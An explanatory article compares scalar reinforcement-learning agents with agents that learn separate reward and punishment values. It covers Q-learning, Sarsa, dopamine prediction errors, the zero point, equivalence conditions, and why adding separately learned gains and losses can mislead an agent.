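# Separate reward and punishment channels in reinforcement learning

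## Learning from reward and punishment with a single value

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. After each action the agent receives a number, and it becomes more likely to repeat actions that lead to high numbers and less likely to repeat those that lead to low ones. Most systems put punishment on the same scale, so a robot that hits a wall gets a negative number, which it adds to its other rewards. The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), compares the reward signal to an animal's experience of pleasure or pain, but describes the signal as a single number.

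Some researchers build agents that predict future gains and future losses separately and combine the two predictions only when choosing an action. They do this partly for biological reasons. *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) cites neuroscience studies in which reward and punishment are processed in distinct but interacting pathways. Some also worry that a single total can hide a danger when the expected benefit is larger. Both arguments are easier to judge with some knowledge of the ordinary single-value agent, which already handles punishment better than one might expect.

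### The decision problem

The usual mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state and reward after each action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. The state must therefore include anything about the past that affects future states or rewards.

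For example, a small delivery robot at a junction might have two routes to its goal. A narrow gap leads almost straight there, but the robot sometimes clips the wall. A corridor is safe but takes one more move. Reaching the goal gives a reward of +1, a collision gives −1, and either event ends the run.

| State | Action | Result | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | Enter the gap | Robot is in the gap | 0 |
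| Junction | Enter the corridor | Robot is in the corridor | 0 |
| Gap | Go forward | Goal (90%) or collision (10%) | +1 or −1 |
| Gap | Turn back | Robot is at the junction | 0 |
| Corridor | Go forward | Robot is at the corner | 0 |
| Corner | Go forward | Goal | +1 |

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. To compare policies, the agent needs a score for everything that follows a choice and not just for the next step. That score is the return, the sum of all later rewards, with distant rewards counting for less:

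G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1. When γ is 0, the agent maximizes only the next reward, and as γ approaches 1, it gives later rewards more weight. Discounting also keeps the sum finite in tasks that never end.

With γ = 0.9, the corridor gives +1 on the third move, for a return of 0.81. Going forward in the gap gives 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 on average, and because this comes on the second move, the expected return from the junction is 0.72. The best policy takes the corridor only because its expected return is higher, with no extra weight on avoiding collisions. If the chance of a collision fell to 5%, the two routes would tie at 0.81, and below that the gap would have the higher expected return.

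### Q-learning

The robot does not know the table when it starts. It has to estimate, from experience, the value of each action in each state, Q(s, a): the return it can expect after taking action a in state s. Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, stores these estimates and changes one of them after every move:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the next state, and "max" picks the highest value among the actions a′ available there. The learning rate α (alpha) sets how far the estimate moves.

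The expression in square brackets is the prediction error, which is what the agent received plus what it now expects, minus what it had predicted. The backup is the step that passes value from the next state to the present one. Because Q-learning assumes that the agent will take the highest-valued action next, its backup is a best-case backup.

Suppose that, partway through learning, the robot values entering the gap at 0.30. Once in the gap, it values going forward at 0.60 and turning back at 0.20. The robot enters the gap and receives no reward. The best next action is worth 0.60, which discounting reduces to 0.54, so the prediction error is 0.54 − 0.30 = 0.24. With a learning rate of 0.5, the robot raises its estimate by half the error, from 0.30 to 0.42.

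Now the robot goes forward and collides. The run ends, so there is no later value to back up, and the prediction error is −1 − 0.60 = −1.60. The value of going forward drops to −0.20. The value of entering the gap stays at 0.42, because a one-step backup changes only the action just taken. On the next run the robot enters the gap again. Its best option there is now to turn back, which has a value of 0.20, so the estimate at the junction falls from 0.42 to 0.30. The collision affects the junction only indirectly, because the max uses the 0.20 for turning back and ignores the −0.20 for going forward.

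### Sarsa

A second standard method, Sarsa, backs up the action that the agent actually takes next:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Sarsa is named after the five items in its update: state, action, reward, state, action. The difference from Q-learning matters because learning agents usually sometimes pick an action at random, rather than the one that looks best, to find out about the alternatives. If the robot had happened to turn back after first entering the gap, the prediction error under Sarsa would be 0.9 × 0.20 − 0.30 = −0.12, and the value of entering the gap would fall to 0.24. Q-learning raised it to 0.42 after the same move and reward.

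Textbooks and surveys, including Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), call Sarsa "on-policy" and Q-learning "off-policy". An on-policy method evaluates the behaviour the agent is following, including its random moves, while an off-policy method can evaluate a different behaviour, which for Q-learning is the best one.

Sutton and Barto compare the safety of two agents, Q-learning and Sarsa, in a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Both agents make a random move one time in ten. The Q-learning agent learned the shortest path, which runs along the edge, and its random moves occasionally sent it over the cliff. The Sarsa agent, whose values account for the falls that random moves cause, learned a longer path further from the edge and collected more reward per run while learning. If the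 agents gradually stop making random moves, both end up on the shortest path.

Neither agent in this experiment has a separate system for punishment, but changing the backup made one of them more careful. Showing that a separate loss prediction makes an agent safer therefore requires comparing agents that use the same backup.

### Punishment as a negative number

A scalar agent sums gains and losses into one reward and learns one value per action. This is the normal design. Sutton and Barto suggest giving a can-collecting robot +1 for each can and a negative reward when it bumps into things or somebody yells at it. They also state the reward hypothesis, that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single number.

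The convention has advantages. The agent can rank any two actions because it has only one quantity to maximise, and the designer decides explicitly how many successes a failure cancels. In the example, a collision cancels one delivery. If that seems too lenient, the designer can set the penalty at −10, and the average result of going forward in the gap becomes 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1. The robot then has good reason to stay out, without any change to its learning rule.

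There is also a guarantee. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the true best values with probability 1 under four conditions:

- rewards stay within some fixed bound;
- the agent stores its values in a table, with a separate entry for each state and action;
- the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often; and
- for each entry, the learning rates add up to infinity while their squares add up to a finite number.

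A learning rate of 1/n on the nth visit to an entry satisfies the last condition. The theorem requires rewards to be bounded in size but allows either sign, so it also covers penalties. In *Towards Formalizing Reinforcement Learning Theory*, Zhang (2025) formalised the convergence of Q-learning in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

Requiring a table is a serious restriction, since Watkins had already shown that Q-learning may fail to converge correctly when values are stored in other ways. The theorem doesn't cover agents that use neural networks. For Sarsa, a proof must also specify how the agent explores because, as Singh et al. explain, on-policy updates depend heavily on the actions the agent takes. Sarsa reaches the best policy if the agent keeps trying every action in every state but, in the limit, always chooses the highest-valued action.

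### Dopamine as a prediction error

Neuroscientists use the same prediction error to model dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. In the 1980s and 1990s, Wolfram Schultz's laboratory recorded from dopamine neurons in monkeys that received drops of apple juice. At first the neurons responded to the juice with a burst of activity. After training, they responded this way to a light that came on before the juice, and many of the neurons no longer responded to the juice itself. When the expected juice did not arrive, firing dropped below its normal rate around the time the juice was due. The prediction error is likewise positive for an unexpected reward, zero for a fully predicted one, and negative when a predicted reward does not arrive.

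Sutton and Barto note a mismatch between the simplest model and the neurons. When a reward comes early, the model predicts a dip in activity at the time the reward was originally expected, but the neurons do not show one. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, still rank the hypothesis among the most influential ideas in neuroscience, though they acknowledge that it is controversial.

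Dopamine neurons fire only about four times a second at rest, so a pause in response to punishment can lower their rate by no more than that. Liebenow, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Computational reinforcement learning, reward (and punishment), and dopamine in psychiatric disorders*, argue that this range may be too small to distinguish a mild disappointment from a severe injury. They take this as one reason to model punishment with a separate system.

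### Two predictors instead of one

The alternative design splits each reward into a positive part and a negative part before learning. Wang and Uchibe write these as r⁺ = max(r, 0) and r⁻ = min(r, 0). A gain channel, Q+, predicts only future positive outcomes, and a loss channel, Q−, predicts only future negative outcomes. Some models divide outcomes by whether they are better or worse than expected, instead of by whether they are above or below zero.

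For the robot in the gap, going forward has a Q+ of 0.9 and a Q− of −0.1. A guaranteed reward of 0.8 would have a Q+ of 0.8 and a Q− of 0. A scalar agent stores 0.8 in both cases and cannot distinguish them. Liebenow and colleagues describe a clearer case, where a signal reliably precedes both a reward and a punishment. The two cancel in a single-value learner, so the signal may produce no prediction error after training, whereas two separate predictors would register both the reward and the punishment.

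Losses are negative numbers from here on, so Q− is never above zero, and −0.5 is worse than −0.1. Liebenow and colleagues instead record the size of a loss as a positive number and subtract it, which is equivalent.

Several designs learn about reward and punishment separately. *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation* (2013) proposed one model for future reward and another for future punishment. *Split Q Learning* (Lin, Bouneffouf and Cecchi, 2019) gave Q-learning two tables with adjustable weights. The MaxPain algorithm learns worst-case predictions of punishment alongside the usual best-case predictions of reward. Supporters of MaxPain and related designs claim three benefits, each of which is better treated as a question.

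Wang and Uchibe report more risk-aware behaviour from their version, which has a separate loss channel. But the separate channel is only a benefit if it does something that a different reward could not, and a larger penalty can also make losses weigh more heavily. If the robot multiplies its Q− by 10 before adding the channels, going forward in the gap scores 0.9 − 1.0 = −0.1, the same score the scalar agent got from a larger penalty.

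**Does separating the channels make learning safer?** *Parallel reward and punishment control in humans and robots*, which introduced MaxPain, argues that best-case predictions do not always produce the safest behaviour, and reports much safer early exploration in simulated tasks. But MaxPain changes the backup as well as separating the channels, and the cliff example shows that changing the backup alone can make a large difference.

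Lin and colleagues hope that their approach will help to build more interpretable systems, but their experiments measured performance in computer games, not interpretability. Whether a Q+ of 0.9 and a Q− of −0.1 are more informative than their sum, 0.8, depends on what the two values predict. If each channel assumes a different next action, the pair may describe gains and losses that the agent would never encounter on the same path.

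## What counts as a separate channel

An agent has separate channels if Q+ and Q− each learn from their own prediction error and the two parts of the outcome they receive add up to the original reward. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a more general form, in which a designer can split a reward into any number of channels as long as the weighted sum of the channels equals the original reward.

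This definition does not specify how to divide outcomes between channels. Researchers divide them by their sign, by the sign of the prediction error, or by their source.

### Three ways to divide an outcome

The simplest way to separate the channels is to divide outcomes by sign, as Wang and Uchibe do. Each outcome goes to only one channel, but the other still learns, because in the equations of Liebenow and colleagues it receives a zero. If an agent expects a loss of 10 and receives a gain instead, Q−, the punishment channel's estimate, rises from −10 towards zero.

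If the sign of the prediction error separates the channels, one system learns when an outcome is better than expected and another when it is worse, whether the outcome itself is a gain or a loss.

To divide by source, the designer must know where each part of the reward came from. Gains can go to one channel and penalties to the other, even if both arrive in the same step. *A Story of Two Streams* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2020) uses this method, as does *An efficiency framework for valence processing systems inspired by soft cross-wiring* (Montague, Kishida and colleagues, 2016). The latter models the brain with separate streams of rewards and aversive events, and assumes that any state can have both a positive and a negative value at once.

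Suppose an agent expects +10 and gets +4. If it separates the channels by the sign of the outcome, +4 is a gain, so the gain channel learns from a prediction error of −6. The loss channel predicted zero and received zero, so it does not change. If the agent separates the channels by the sign of the prediction error, the channel for worse-than-expected results learns from the same event. If it separates them by source, a single payment of 4 lowers the gain channel's estimate, Q+. But if the agent received the 10 it expected and then paid an unexpected fee of 6, Q+ was correct and the whole error belongs to the loss channel.

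*Anatomical dissociation of intracerebral signals for reward and punishment prediction errors* concludes from earlier brain-imaging, drug and lesion studies that specialised brain regions are divided by whether they serve reward learning or punishment learning, not by whether the prediction error is positive or negative. The reward system would therefore also process the negative error that occurs when a reward is smaller than expected.

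An outcome can be both good and bad, as in the Iowa Gambling Task, a psychological test in which players draw cards from four decks. Every card pays a fixed sum, and some also carry a loss. One card in deck A pays 100 and costs 150. Lin and colleagues give their ordinary Q-learning agent only the total, −50, but give their divided agents both +100 and −150. An agent that assigned the total to a channel by its sign would send −50 to the loss channel and zero to the gain channel. An agent that assigned it by prediction error would treat −50 as a bad result if it expected the deck's average of −25, and as a good one if it expected −100.

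The choice also affects what the channels predict for a whole deck. The payoffs that Lin and colleagues list give these averages per card:

| Deck | Total | Q+ and Q−, dividing the total by sign | Q+ and Q−, dividing by source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: pays 100, costs 150 to 350 on half the cards | −25 | +50 and −75 | +100 and −125 |
| B: pays 100, costs 1,250 on one card in ten | −25 | +90 and −115 | +100 and −125 |
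| D: pays 50, costs 250 on one card in ten | +25 | +45 and −20 | +50 and −25 |

An agent that splits each outcome by source records the losses in full but cannot distinguish deck A, which has frequent moderate losses, from deck B, which has rare large ones. Splitting the total by sign distinguishes the two decks but understates the player's losses.

The result of dividing by sign also depends on the length of a time step. If the payment of 100 arrives one step before the cost of 150, each channel receives its full amount. If both arrive in the same step, they sum to −50, and only the punishment channel receives anything. Liebenow and colleagues' equations take one outcome per step, so they separate a reward from a punishment only when the two arrive in different steps.

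Splitting prediction errors by sign doesn't by itself produce a Q+ and a Q−. Suppose an action gives a reward of +10 or +4 with equal probability. A scalar agent learns a value of about 7 but keeps making errors of about +3 and −3. If one table accumulated the positive errors and another the negative ones, their sum would stay near 7, but the first would grow and the second would fall without limit, so neither would predict future gains or losses. Other models keep one table and apply different learning rates to positive and negative errors, so they don't have separate channels.

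### The zero point

The zero point is the outcome level that separates a gain from a loss. For a scalar agent in a task that never ends, its position makes no difference to the best policy. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the value of every action by

c + γc + γ²c + … = c/(1 − γ)

With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises every value by 10. The ranking of the actions stays the same.

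Adding a constant to every reward can change a divided agent's behavior. For example, an agent might choose repeatedly between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a gamble with equal chances of +1 and −0.5. The gamble's average reward is 0.25, so a scalar agent gambles. An agent that triples the weight of losses values the gamble at 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 per step, so it plays safe. Adding 1 to every reward raises the safe reward to 1 and the gamble's outcomes to 2 and 0.5. Both outcomes now go to the gain channel, so the agent has no losses to triple. It gambles because the gamble's average reward is now 1.25, which is more than the safe reward of 1.

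An engineer could cause this by accident, since there are good reasons to shift rewards. In *Reward Centering*, Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024) added constants between −8 and 8 to the rewards in a queueing task. The best policy stayed the same, but ordinary Q-learning learned at a substantially different speed. They recommend subtracting a running average from the rewards, which removed the problem. In an agent that separates outcomes by sign, the same correction would turn every below-average reward into a loss. Some models of human learning deliberately let the zero point move with context.

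If an agent divides by prediction error, adding a constant c to every reward has no lasting effect in a continuing task, because the errors are the same as before once the value estimates have risen by c/(1 − γ). If it divides by source, the designer has to decide which stream the constant belongs to. Adding 1 to the reward stream, for example, doesn't change the punishment stream.

A scalar agent's best policy can also stay the same when the change in reward varies from move to move. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) restates a 1999 theorem by Ng, Harada and Russell that adding a term of the form γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) preserves the best policies, where Φ assigns a number to each state. The term lowers the value of every action in state s by the same amount, Φ(s). Designers use such terms as hints, for instance to reward a robot for getting closer to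 its goal. But the term can be positive for one move and negative for another, so in a divided agent it can push outcomes across the zero point in both directions. Adding a constant c is the special case in which Φ equals −c/(1 − γ) everywhere.

In tasks that can end, the theorem needs a further condition, usually that Φ is zero in every final state. Adding a constant to every reward breaks this condition. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, explain that such a shift is harmless if all paths from a given state have the same length, but can change the best policy if some end sooner. In their example, an agent moves through a grid and receives a reward of −1 for each step until it reaches a goal. If each step gives +1 instead, the best policy is to avoid the goal.

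The delivery robot has the same problem. If the designer adds 1 to every reward, the corridor gives rewards of 1, 1 and 2, for a return of 3.52. But the robot can also enter the gap, turn back, and repeat this forever, collecting 1 on every move for a return of 10. Because the loop has the higher return, the robot would never deliver anything. In such tasks, the zero point matters to a scalar agent too, because the agent receives zero after the run ends.

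### When separation changes nothing

Suppose a scalar agent and a divided agent face the same task. The divided agent's two tables use the same learning rate α and discount γ as the scalar agent, and for every action its starting values add up to the scalar agent's. Both channels also use the same next action, a*, in the backup. Their prediction errors are:

δ⁺ = r⁺ + γQ⁺(s′, a*) − Q⁺(s, a)

δ⁻ = r⁻ + γQ⁻(s′, a*) − Q⁻(s, a)

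Since r⁺ + r⁻ = r, adding the two lines gives

δ⁺ + δ⁻ = r + γ[Q⁺(s′, a*) + Q⁻(s′, a*)] − [Q⁺(s, a) + Q⁻(s, a)]

The sums in brackets are the scalar agent's values, so the right-hand side is the scalar prediction error. Multiplying both sides by α shows that the two updates add up to the scalar update. The two tables therefore still sum to the scalar table after the first step, and by the same argument after every later step. If both agents choose from these totals by the same rule, with the same random draws, they take the same action at every step.

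In the earlier example of the robot entering the gap, the scalar agent valued entering at 0.30 and then going forward at 0.60, and it raised the first value to 0.42. A divided agent might store these values as 0.50 − 0.20 and 0.75 − 0.15. Its gain error is 0.9 × 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.175, and its loss error is −0.9 × 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.065. With a learning rate of 0.5, Q+ becomes 0.5875 and Q− becomes −0.1675, which add up to the scalar agent's 0.42.

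The result holds for Sarsa if a* is the action the agent takes next, and for Q-learning if a* is the action with the highest total. It does not hold if each channel uses the action with the highest value in that channel alone. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) studies sub-agents with their own rewards and a central arbitrator that picks the action with the highest summed value. This arrangement reaches the best overall policy if each sub-agent learns by Sarsa, but can end up with a worse one if each runs Q-learning on its own. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) also obtains equivalence by using the same next action in every component's backup.

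MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, proved a related result about the correct values rather than the estimates made during learning. For any single policy, the values of the reward's components add up to the value of the whole reward, because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This holds regardless of learning rates or starting values.

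So separating the tables does not, by itself, make an agent safer or help it learn faster. If an agent with separate tables outperforms a scalar one, some other difference between them must be the cause.

### What breaks the equivalence

The two agents can behave differently if the channels have:

- different weights;
- different learning rates;
- different discounts;
- different next actions in their backups;
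- a nonlinear rule for combining them;
- separate memories or neural networks; or
- separate policies.

Different weights are the easiest for a scalar agent to imitate. If an agent scores each action by w⁺Q⁺ + w⁻Q⁻ and uses this score to choose the next action in both backups, the score follows the ordinary scalar update for a reward of w⁺r⁺ + w⁻r⁻. This is why multiplying the robot's Q⁻ by 10 gave the same score as raising the collision penalty to −10. Separate tables still have a practical advantage because, as MacGlashan and colleagues note, the weights can change without changing what each component has to predict. A designer can score the current policy under new weights immediately, though finding the best policy for those weights takes more learning.

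Giving the channels different learning rates may have only a temporary effect. If the policy is fixed, the values are stored in a table, and the learning rates shrink in the usual way, each channel still converges to its correct value, and so does the sum. But if the agent chooses actions using the values it is learning, those values also influence what it experiences. If its loss channel learns quickly, the robot may avoid the gap after one collision and take a long time to discover that it usually gets through.

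Giving the reward and punishment channels different discount factors changes the agent's goal. Wang and Uchibe allow each channel its own discount factor and learning rate. Suppose a gain of 1 and a loss of 0.5 are both ten discounted steps away. With a shared discount factor of 0.9, their total value is +0.17. If the loss channel uses 0.99, the gain is still worth 0.35 but the loss is worth −0.45, so the total is −0.10. A larger penalty with a shared discount factor could give the same total, but only at one delay, because with separate factors each further step increases the loss's weight relative to the gain by 10%.

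Different backups can also change the goal, since the two channels may then be predicting the results of different courses of action.

A nonlinear combination can impose priorities that a sum cannot guarantee. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) learns one value for reward and one for violations of norms. It first keeps only the actions that score best on violations, then picks the most rewarding of these. The paper's reason is that if rewards have no upper limit, an agent with a single total might find a violation worthwhile. *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning* (2023) likewise notes that when rewards are summed, a low-priority task with large enough rewards can outweigh a high-priority one. A robot that chose actions in this two-step way, with collisions as the violations, would take the corridor even if the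 gap caused a collision only once in a million trips. If the range of rewards is known in advance, though, a large enough penalty in a sum may lead to the same choices.

Nonlinear functions also have uses unrelated to risk. Van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, store values on a logarithmic scale so that small differences between actions can still be detected when the discount factor is low. The logarithm of a negative number is undefined, so the method learns separate values for positive and negative rewards.

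With neural networks, separating rewards can change learning even when the designer doesn't intend it to. MacGlashan and colleagues split the reward into components in soft actor-critic, a standard method that keeps two value networks and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating value. Across eight simulated control tasks, the straightforward split version performed significantly worse than the original. One cause was that it took the lower estimate for each component separately. If one network predicts 0.9 and −0.3 for two components and the other predicts 0.7 and −0.1, both totals are 0.6, but the lower estimates add up to 0.4. Performance improved when the agent took all the components from the network with the lower total. With a further correction for conflicts between the components during training, the split version slightly outperformed the original.

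Many agents store past moves and learn from random samples of them. Wang and Uchibe test separate stores for reward and punishment. If the two channels learn from different samples, their updates come from different moves and cannot be added into one scalar update.

Separate policies are the most complete form of separation, because the agent may never look for the action with the best total. Wang and Uchibe's agent draws its actions from a weighted mixture of a reward-seeking policy and a pain-avoiding one, although each policy also influences the other during learning. Without that influence, a mixture can miss a good compromise. Suppose one action brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 10, a second brings a gain of 7 and a loss of 2, and a third brings neither gain nor loss. The second has the best total, but the mixture never chooses it, because a purely reward-seeking policy picks the first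 and a purely pain-avoiding policy picks the third.

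## Why separately learned gains and losses cannot simply be added

An agent that picks the action with the highest Q+ + Q− behaves like a scalar agent if both channels use the same next action in their backups. Many divided agents instead run ordinary Q-learning in each channel, so each channel's backup uses the next action that is best for that channel alone. With enough experience, each channel's values become correct for its own policy, but the two policies may differ. When they do, the sum is not the value of any policy the agent could follow.

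### A worked example

Suppose an agent chooses between actions A and B. Action B gives a gain of 3 and ends the task. Action A gives nothing and leads to a second state, where the agent chooses between x and y. Option x gives a gain of 10 and a loss of 12, and option y gives nothing. The agent does not discount outcomes and divides them by source, so for x the reward channel receives 10 and the punishment channel receives −12.

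The total for x is −2, so the agent's best choice after A is y, which gives 0. It should therefore choose B.

The agent chooses A because each channel backs up the value of its own best next action. In the gain channel that action is x, so Q+ for A is 10. In the loss channel it is y, which avoids the loss, so Q− for A is 0. The sum is 10, which beats the alternative's 3. At the second state, however, the agent compares the total for each action, −2 for x and 0 for y, so it picks y and gets nothing. More training does not help, because each channel's estimate is already correct. After A the agent can gain 10 or avoid any loss, but not both in the same run.

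A worst-case backup in the loss channel can also lead to the wrong choice. In the example above, it gives −12, so the total for A is −2 and the agent correctly chooses B. But suppose that y now brings a gain of 8. The agent could take A, choose y and end up with 8. The best-case gain is still 10 and the worst-case loss is still −12, so the total for A still includes a loss that the agent would never choose to incur. The agent therefore values A at −2 and wrongly chooses B, which gives it only 3.

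Lin and colleagues' Split Q-learning uses best-case backups for both gains and losses, while MaxPain uses a worst-case backup for losses.

A different formula for combining the channels would not solve the problem. In both versions of the task, the best-case gain after A is 10, the best-case loss is 0, the worst-case loss is −12, and B yields 3. But B is the right choice in the first version and A in the second, because the versions differ in which gains and losses occur together, which these numbers don't include. Any rule that uses only these numbers makes the same choice in both versions, so it must be wrong in one of them.

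### How large the error can be

The two sums do at least set limits on the true value. Let Q* be the highest expected total that the agent can obtain after taking a given action in a given state. Let Q⁺max be the largest gains that any policy could obtain from there, Q⁻max the mildest losses (those closest to zero), and Q⁻min the heaviest. If both channels have the same discount and the same weight, then

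Q⁺max + Q⁻min ≤ Q* ≤ Q⁺max + Q⁻max

The proof uses the fact that, for any single policy, the expected gains and losses add up to the expected total.

The inequality on the right holds because the best overall policy, whose total is Q*, has gains of at most Q⁺max and losses no milder than Q⁻max. No single policy can do better than the largest gains from one policy combined with the mildest losses from another.

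The inequality on the left holds because the agent could follow the policy that collects the largest gains and ignores losses. This policy's gains are Q⁺max, and its losses are no heavier than Q⁻min, the worst possible. Q* is at least as high as this policy's total, so it is at least Q⁺max + Q⁻min.

In the example, the limits for A are −2 and 10 in both versions, and the true values are 0 and 8. The distance between the limits, 12, is how much the agent's later choices can change its losses. If later choices do not affect losses, the limits are equal and both sums are exact. Otherwise, the limits show which action is better only when one action's lower limit is above the other's upper limit. The reward of 3 for B falls inside the range for A, so the limits do not show whether A or B is better.

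The limits apply to fully learned values, but estimates can fall outside them during learning. If gains and losses have different weights or discounts, the agent's combined score is no longer the original return, and the limits from the same argument apply to that score instead.

### Evaluating one course of action

The remedy is same-policy evaluation, computing both channels for the one course of action the agent will follow. In the first version of the example, the agent will choose y after A, so both channels back up the value of y. The total is 0 + 0 = 0, and the agent takes B. In the second version, Q+ for A is 8 instead of 10 because the agent will not collect the 10. The total is 8 + 0 = 8, and the agent takes A.

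In 2003, Russell and Zimdars argued for a design in which a central arbitrator adds up the sub-agents' values, rather than one in which the sub-agents recommend actions. A recommendation doesn't show how much worse the other actions are, and the arbitrator needs to know this to find a good compromise.

If each sub-agent runs Q-learning on its own reward, it calculates its values as if it will also choose every later action, but the arbitrator will choose them. *Orchestrated Value Mapping for Reinforcement Learning* notes that Russell and Zimdars used a counterexample to show that the resulting policy may not be optimal. Local Sarsa avoids this problem by updating each sub-agent's values using the action the arbitrator chooses next, so all the sub-agents learn about the same behaviour.

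Q-learning avoids this problem too if every channel backs up the action with the highest total, as in the equivalence result. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Dimensional Reward Functions* (2021) describes two deep-learning methods that differ in their backups. RD² backs up the action with the highest total, while the Hybrid Reward Architecture uses each channel's own best action. Both have a separate output for each source of reward, so you can't tell from the network's structure which backup an agent uses.

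Another approach is to keep separate values but train only one policy. *Automated Hybrid Reward Scheduling via Large Language Models for Robotic Skill Learning* (2025) describes a robot controller that learns a value for each part of the reward. It calculates how the policy should change for each part, then adds these changes together to update the policy. Because every value describes the policy the robot is following, the values are all based on the same future behavior.

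### Hybrid Reward Architecture

Some researchers knowingly accept a sum that differs from the true value because it is easier to learn. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (van Seijen, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) splits the reward of a game into many parts and gives each part its own output, or head, on a neural network. The reward from one piece of fruit doesn't depend on most of the game, so the head that predicts it has a simpler function to learn. The agent picks the action with the highest sum across heads.

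They tried two backups. The first uses the best case in each head, and they acknowledge that acting on the sum does not generally give the best policy. The second averages over all the next actions, as if the agent moved at random from then on. These values add up correctly because all the heads evaluate the same random behaviour, but the agent will not behave that way. In the first version of the example, random choice after A gives 5 − 6 = −1, so the agent correctly chooses B. In the second version of the example, it gives 9 − 6 = 3, a tie with B, although A is really worth 8.

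In the first experiment, an agent moved around a 10 × 10 grid to collect five pieces of fruit placed at random among ten possible locations. The hybrid agent had ten heads, one for each location. It clearly outperformed a deep Q-network (a neural network trained by Q-learning) with the same network layout. The hybrid agent did best with the random-move backup, while the deep Q-network did best with the usual best-case backup.

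The second experiment used the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, in which the player eats pellets and avoids ghosts. The hybrid agent scored 25,304 points from the standard start, compared with 15,693 for a human player and 6,673 for the best earlier algorithm. The agent also received the positions of the objects and built nearly 1,800 simple predictors for reaching particular places on the maps, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of separate values. But a standard method given similar object positions scored only 2,423, so the positions alone do not explain the result.

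Adding gains and losses also caused a problem in the game. An earlier version, which gave contact with a ghost a weight of −1,000, reached about 10,000 points and then got worse. With a plain sum, a ghost weight that suited a full board was too cautious when only a few pellets were left, because the ghost values then outweighed the pellet values. The agent had trouble finishing levels, and further learning made it avoid ghosts even more. Van Seijen and colleagues fixed this by rescaling the combined values of everything that scores points to between 0 and 1, and reducing the ghost weight to −10.

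### Multi-advisor learning

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) compares three backups for agents of this kind, whose parts it calls advisors. "Egocentric" planning assumes that the advisor's own best action comes next, and "agnostic" planning assumes a random action. "Empathic" planning, which is same-policy evaluation, assumes the action that the whole agent would choose. The table shows the value of A in the worked example under these assumptions and under the mixed best-case and worst-case backup. B yields 3 in both versions.

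| Assumed next action | Value of A if y brings nothing | Value of A if y brings 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Best in each channel (egocentric) | 10 + 0 = 10 | 10 + 0 = 10 |
| Best for gains, worst for losses | 10 − 12 = −2 | 10 − 12 = −2 |
| Random (agnostic) | 5 − 6 = −1 | 9 − 6 = 3 |
| The agent's own choice (empathic) | 0 + 0 = 0 | 8 + 0 = 8 |

Egocentric planning overestimates the value of states in which the advisors have different best actions. Laroche and colleagues show that this can make an agent stop moving. Suppose the agent can reach either of two goals in one move, each worth 1, and reaching one ends the run. Going to a goal has a total value of 1. If the agent waits, each advisor assumes that the agent will go to that advisor's goal next. With γ = 0.9, each advisor therefore values waiting at 0.9, for a total of 1.8. The agent waits, and because the calculation is the same on every move,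 it never reaches a goal. Laroche and colleagues call such a state an attractor. Adding randomness does not help, because waiting has a higher total value than going to either goal.

Adding separately learned gains and losses can make an agent pass up a worthwhile option, because the two values can be based on different future actions. Suppose the agent can either wait or take an option that brings a gain of 10 and a loss of 2 and ends the run. Taking the option is worth 8. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, waiting is worth 9 in the gain channel, where the value is calculated as if the agent takes the option next, and 0 in the loss channel, where it is calculated as if the agent never does. Waiting therefore has a total value of 9, so the agent keeps waiting and never collects the net gain of 8. At this discount factor, the same thing happens whenever the loss is more than a tenth of the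 gain.

A lower discount factor reduces the problem. Laroche and colleagues prove that there are no attractors if γ is at most 1/(n − 1), where n is the number of actions, in a predictable task where the agent can undo any move and no reward is negative. With four directions of movement, the limit is one third. But the last condition excludes punishment. If the option has a gain of 10 and a loss of −8, then even at γ = 1/3 waiting is worth 3.3 and taking the option is worth 2.

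Agnostic planning has no attractors, but it overestimates danger because it assumes that the agent might do anything next. Laroche and colleagues give the example of a bridge, which such an agent would avoid because random steps could take it over the side. Empathic planning has neither problem. Laroche and colleagues prove that it converges to the best overall policy if every advisor receives the full state. If advisors receive only part of the state, they cannot predict the whole agent's next action, and the guarantee no longer holds. This limitation matters for an agent with dozens of advisors that each track one piece of fruit, but a gain channel and a loss channel can easily both receive the full state.

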